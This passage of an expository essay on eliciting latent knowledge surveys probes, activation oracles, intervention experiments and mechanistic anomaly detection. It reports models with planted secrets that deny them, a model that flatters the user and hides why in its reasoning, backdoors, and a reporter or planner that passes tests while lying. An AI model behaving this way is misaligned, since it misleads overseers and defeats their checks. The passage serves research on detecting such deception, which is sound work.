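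Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods from both families on Llama models. They began with school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, by less than 5 when it was extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when it was a change of tense. They suggest that the methods find whatever property is most prominent in the model's activations.

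A test on political statements supports this explanation. Each statement had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method agreed better with the political labels than with the accuracy labels. The one exception, a method that combined many directions along which the activations vary, did less well in a similar test on offensive comments.

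In the next test, most of the unlabelled examples were of one kind, as they would be for someone trying to detect rare sabotage. The methods had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were harmless, only a probe fitted on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B, so it would be risky to assume that it works on another model.

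Finally, they mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgements, which a careful method should give middling scores. Some methods had AUROCs above 0.8 on the mathematics, but all of them scored the value judgements about as extremely as the mathematics. The shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mentions a method that classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

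Combining several predictors, or the two families, sometimes helped but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every kind of method and that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic. Their main warning is that these methods are most useful in practice when nobody has correct labels, so a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

### Models that read another model's activations

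A probe judges one property, but some reporters can answer any question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. They insert each activation v from the target into the oracle by replacing the oracle's own activation h with

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The oracle thus receives the direction of the target's activation, scaled to the size of its own activations. The training set had about a million examples, which included questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of nearby words.

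Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models with planted secrets, including those that Cywiński and colleagues had trained. The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier technique that examined the model's internals. In another task, a model followed encoded instructions that it never revealed, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. The other two tasks used the models that deny knowing the user's sex and models trained to give bad advice. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on every task except the encoded instructions, where simply prompting the target worked better.

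Someone who read only the transcripts would be fooled in some of these cases, because the text didn't reveal the secrets and some models denied having any. An oracle that only reconstructed the text and answered like a reader could hardly have recovered the words, which is evidence against one simple kind of human simulator. But the text only left out the secret, while the vault's footage strongly supports a false answer. The researchers had also planted each secret, so they knew what to ask about.

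Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, studied a situation closer to the vault case. They found prompts for which Qwen 3 32B changed its answer to please the user and then defended the new answer without mentioning the user. Anyone who trusted this reasoning would be misled about why the model gave its answer. Given the whole response, an oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, but it was evaluated on the same examples used to fit it, and the oracle was tested on only 20 prompts.

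In another test, the target model read either a complete problem or one with a vital number missing. Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle activations from 54 phrases that appeared in both versions, so only the target's state could differ. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs and never identified what was missing. The researchers suspect text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby words and answers from them. This is similar to human simulation, since in both cases the answers come from what a reader could see.

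The oracles do sometimes detect something that the text doesn't show. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards talk of pirates, an oracle detected the change before the model's text had visibly changed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some poor results reflect a bias towards answering "no" rather than a lack of information. On one test for flattery, an oracle was right only half the time, but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Such a bias cannot explain the 0.60, which was already an AUROC, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

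An oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one given them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends removing the activations as a standard check. Rewarding accuracy does not remove the problem if accuracy is judged against the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) aims to reduce invented details, but its training questions are about the text that produced the activations. A reporter could learn to describe the text faithfully and still mislead people when the text is misleading.

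### Changing the state and explaining the answer

Causey held that a correlation between two distinct things needs an explanation. For a reporter, the nearest equivalent is an explanation of how the model's internal state produces its predictions and how the reporter turns that state into an answer. Such an explanation could show when the link fails, as the theory of electrons showed when the Wiedemann-Franz law fails.

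An experiment can provide part of this account by changing the state and observing what follows. Suppose the thief's fake screen rips after he has left. If a variable represents the diamond, changing it from "present" to "gone" should change the predicted footage after the rip but not before it. If the variable represents what the camera shows, the earlier footage should change too. We cannot tell which one it represents from a probe's score on ordinary cases.

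*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), on which Activation Oracles build, uses a similar argument. Its decoder, a model that answers questions about activations, could also steer the target model into behaviour it had not shown in training. The paper takes this as a sign that the decoder reads activations correctly. But good reading does not guarantee such control, as the weak effects of steering along truth directions show. Successful steering is also weaker evidence of correct reading than it seems, because steering that makes a model talk about diamonds need not act on the variable that tracks this particular diamond.

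Abram Demski proposed in the contest that experiments of this kind should be part of a reporter's training. The procedure works as follows.

1. The trainers choose an alternative fact, for example that the diamond has gone.
2. They find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
3. They rerun the rest of the predictor's computation from the changed state.
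4. They ask the reporter further questions, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor, called the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alternative fact from the alteration and simulates a human who has been told that fact. The smallest change in step 2 is then a change to the signal, and the later answers are all plausible, so the reporter passes every test without using the diamond's position.

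This counterexample is most dangerous when training rewards the reporter for passing the test, because training can then produce a reporter that specialises in passing it. An experiment gives stronger evidence if it is kept out of training and designed separately by someone who has studied the predictor. The experimenter may still alter the wrong variable, since she usually finds the variable with the same kind of mapping she wants to test.

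A complete explanation would remove this doubt, but Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, consider full reverse-engineering still intractable for large, complicated models. For now, complete explanation is mostly a standard to aim for.

### When no internal state fits the question

All of these methods assume that the model has some state for the reporter to translate. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers helped develop Activation Oracles, describes a case where this assumption may fail. A language model may represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing the conclusion. An oracle that has learned to predict nationality could then combine the clues itself and output "Irish".

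The answer might be true, but it would misreport the model's beliefs. Removing the activations would not expose the mistake, because the clues are in them. Finding it would require checking whether the target model behaves as if the user were Irish, for instance in its guesses about where the user grew up. Anthropic notes that simple probes are more likely to extract only what is already present. But they may miss a belief that the model stores in a complicated form.

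The Alignment Research Center describes a less extreme difficulty. A predictor could keep a list of claims in some internal language, where each claim's place depends on the order in which the predictor detected the facts. It would then have a state for "the diamond is in the room", but not in a fixed place where a probe could look for it.

Some questions have no definite answer, as with the political value judgements that Canavan and colleagues used. In Nagel's terms, a bridge principle connects two things, and here one of them is missing. A probe still produces a number, because its formula gives one for any activations. A trustworthy reporter would need a way to indicate that nothing in the model matches the question.

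### Declining to answer

The simplest way to let a reporter decline is to ask it the same question repeatedly. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy was 46.6 per cent without this filter. With it, the oracle answered 19.4 per cent of the questions and got 94.3 per cent of those right. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer about 194 and get 11 wrong, instead of 534, but it would also withhold about 283 correct answers.

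An oracle's own statement of its confidence is less useful. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five measures of confidence on four oracles, again using secret words. A measure is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. The confidence that an oracle stated carried no useful signal. In one pair of samples, the stated confidence was 100 per cent for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among twenty samples gave 75 per cent to the right one and 10 per cent to the wrong one. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each word directly worked best.

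Agreement between samples measures how consistent an answer is, which helps catch errors that are scattered guesses, but a human simulator's errors are systematic. Given the photograph, it will answer that the diamond is safe all twenty times, and the filter will accept the answer. Its confidence could be perfectly calibrated on random plans and still be useless for the plan the planner picks.

A measure of confidence can also become unreliable outside the range of cases it was fitted to. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes used to estimate confidence carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same subject, but not consistently to other subjects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, concludes that changes in the type of input remain a difficult problem for both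 probes and language models used as classifiers.

### Detecting that a mapping has left its range

A warning system could look at how the model reached its output instead of how unusual the input is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an action that a model takes for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can fully describe them. The detector needs a trusted set of cases in which the model works normally, and it checks whether the model produced a new output in the same way.

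Lyons Keenan and colleagues test for this by making many small random changes to the model's weights. For each changed version, they measure how badly it does on the trusted cases and how far its output on the new case moves from the original. If the outputs on the trusted and new cases depend on the same parts of the network, the two measures tend to rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that the new output depends on different parts.

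They tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. On language models it detected several types with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the attacker had disguised the activations. The evidence that it detects unfamiliar inputs in general is preliminary and comes from image models. Johnston and colleagues had tried many other detectors on the quirky language models and found none that worked across all models and tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC on every set of questions outside arithmetic was below 0.8 and often close to chance.

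The detector also has to monitor the predictor. A human simulator answers in the same way whether or not there is a photograph in front of the lens, so a detector that monitors only the reporter would detect no change. What changes is the cause of the predictor's output. It predicts a picture of a diamond on an ordinary night because there is a diamond in the room, and in the deceptive case because of the photograph.

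Knowing what kind of abnormality has occurred would also help. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a measurement fault, which changes only the recorded value, from a change in the underlying process, which can also affect whatever depends on it. For example, a broken camera changes only the footage. A theft may also change what a buyer finds in the vault. A thief who steals the diamond and hangs up a photograph of it causes both kinds of abnormality.

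Even a good detector can fail when a planner searches for the best-looking plan. Suppose the detector flags 98 of the 100 lying plans among the million, along with 1 per cent of the honest ones, and the owner rejects everything it flags. She loses about 10,000 honest plans but still has about 990,000. If the planner then ranks the remaining plans by the human simulator's answers, it will choose one of the two unflagged lying plans, because their footage looks safer than that of any honest plan.
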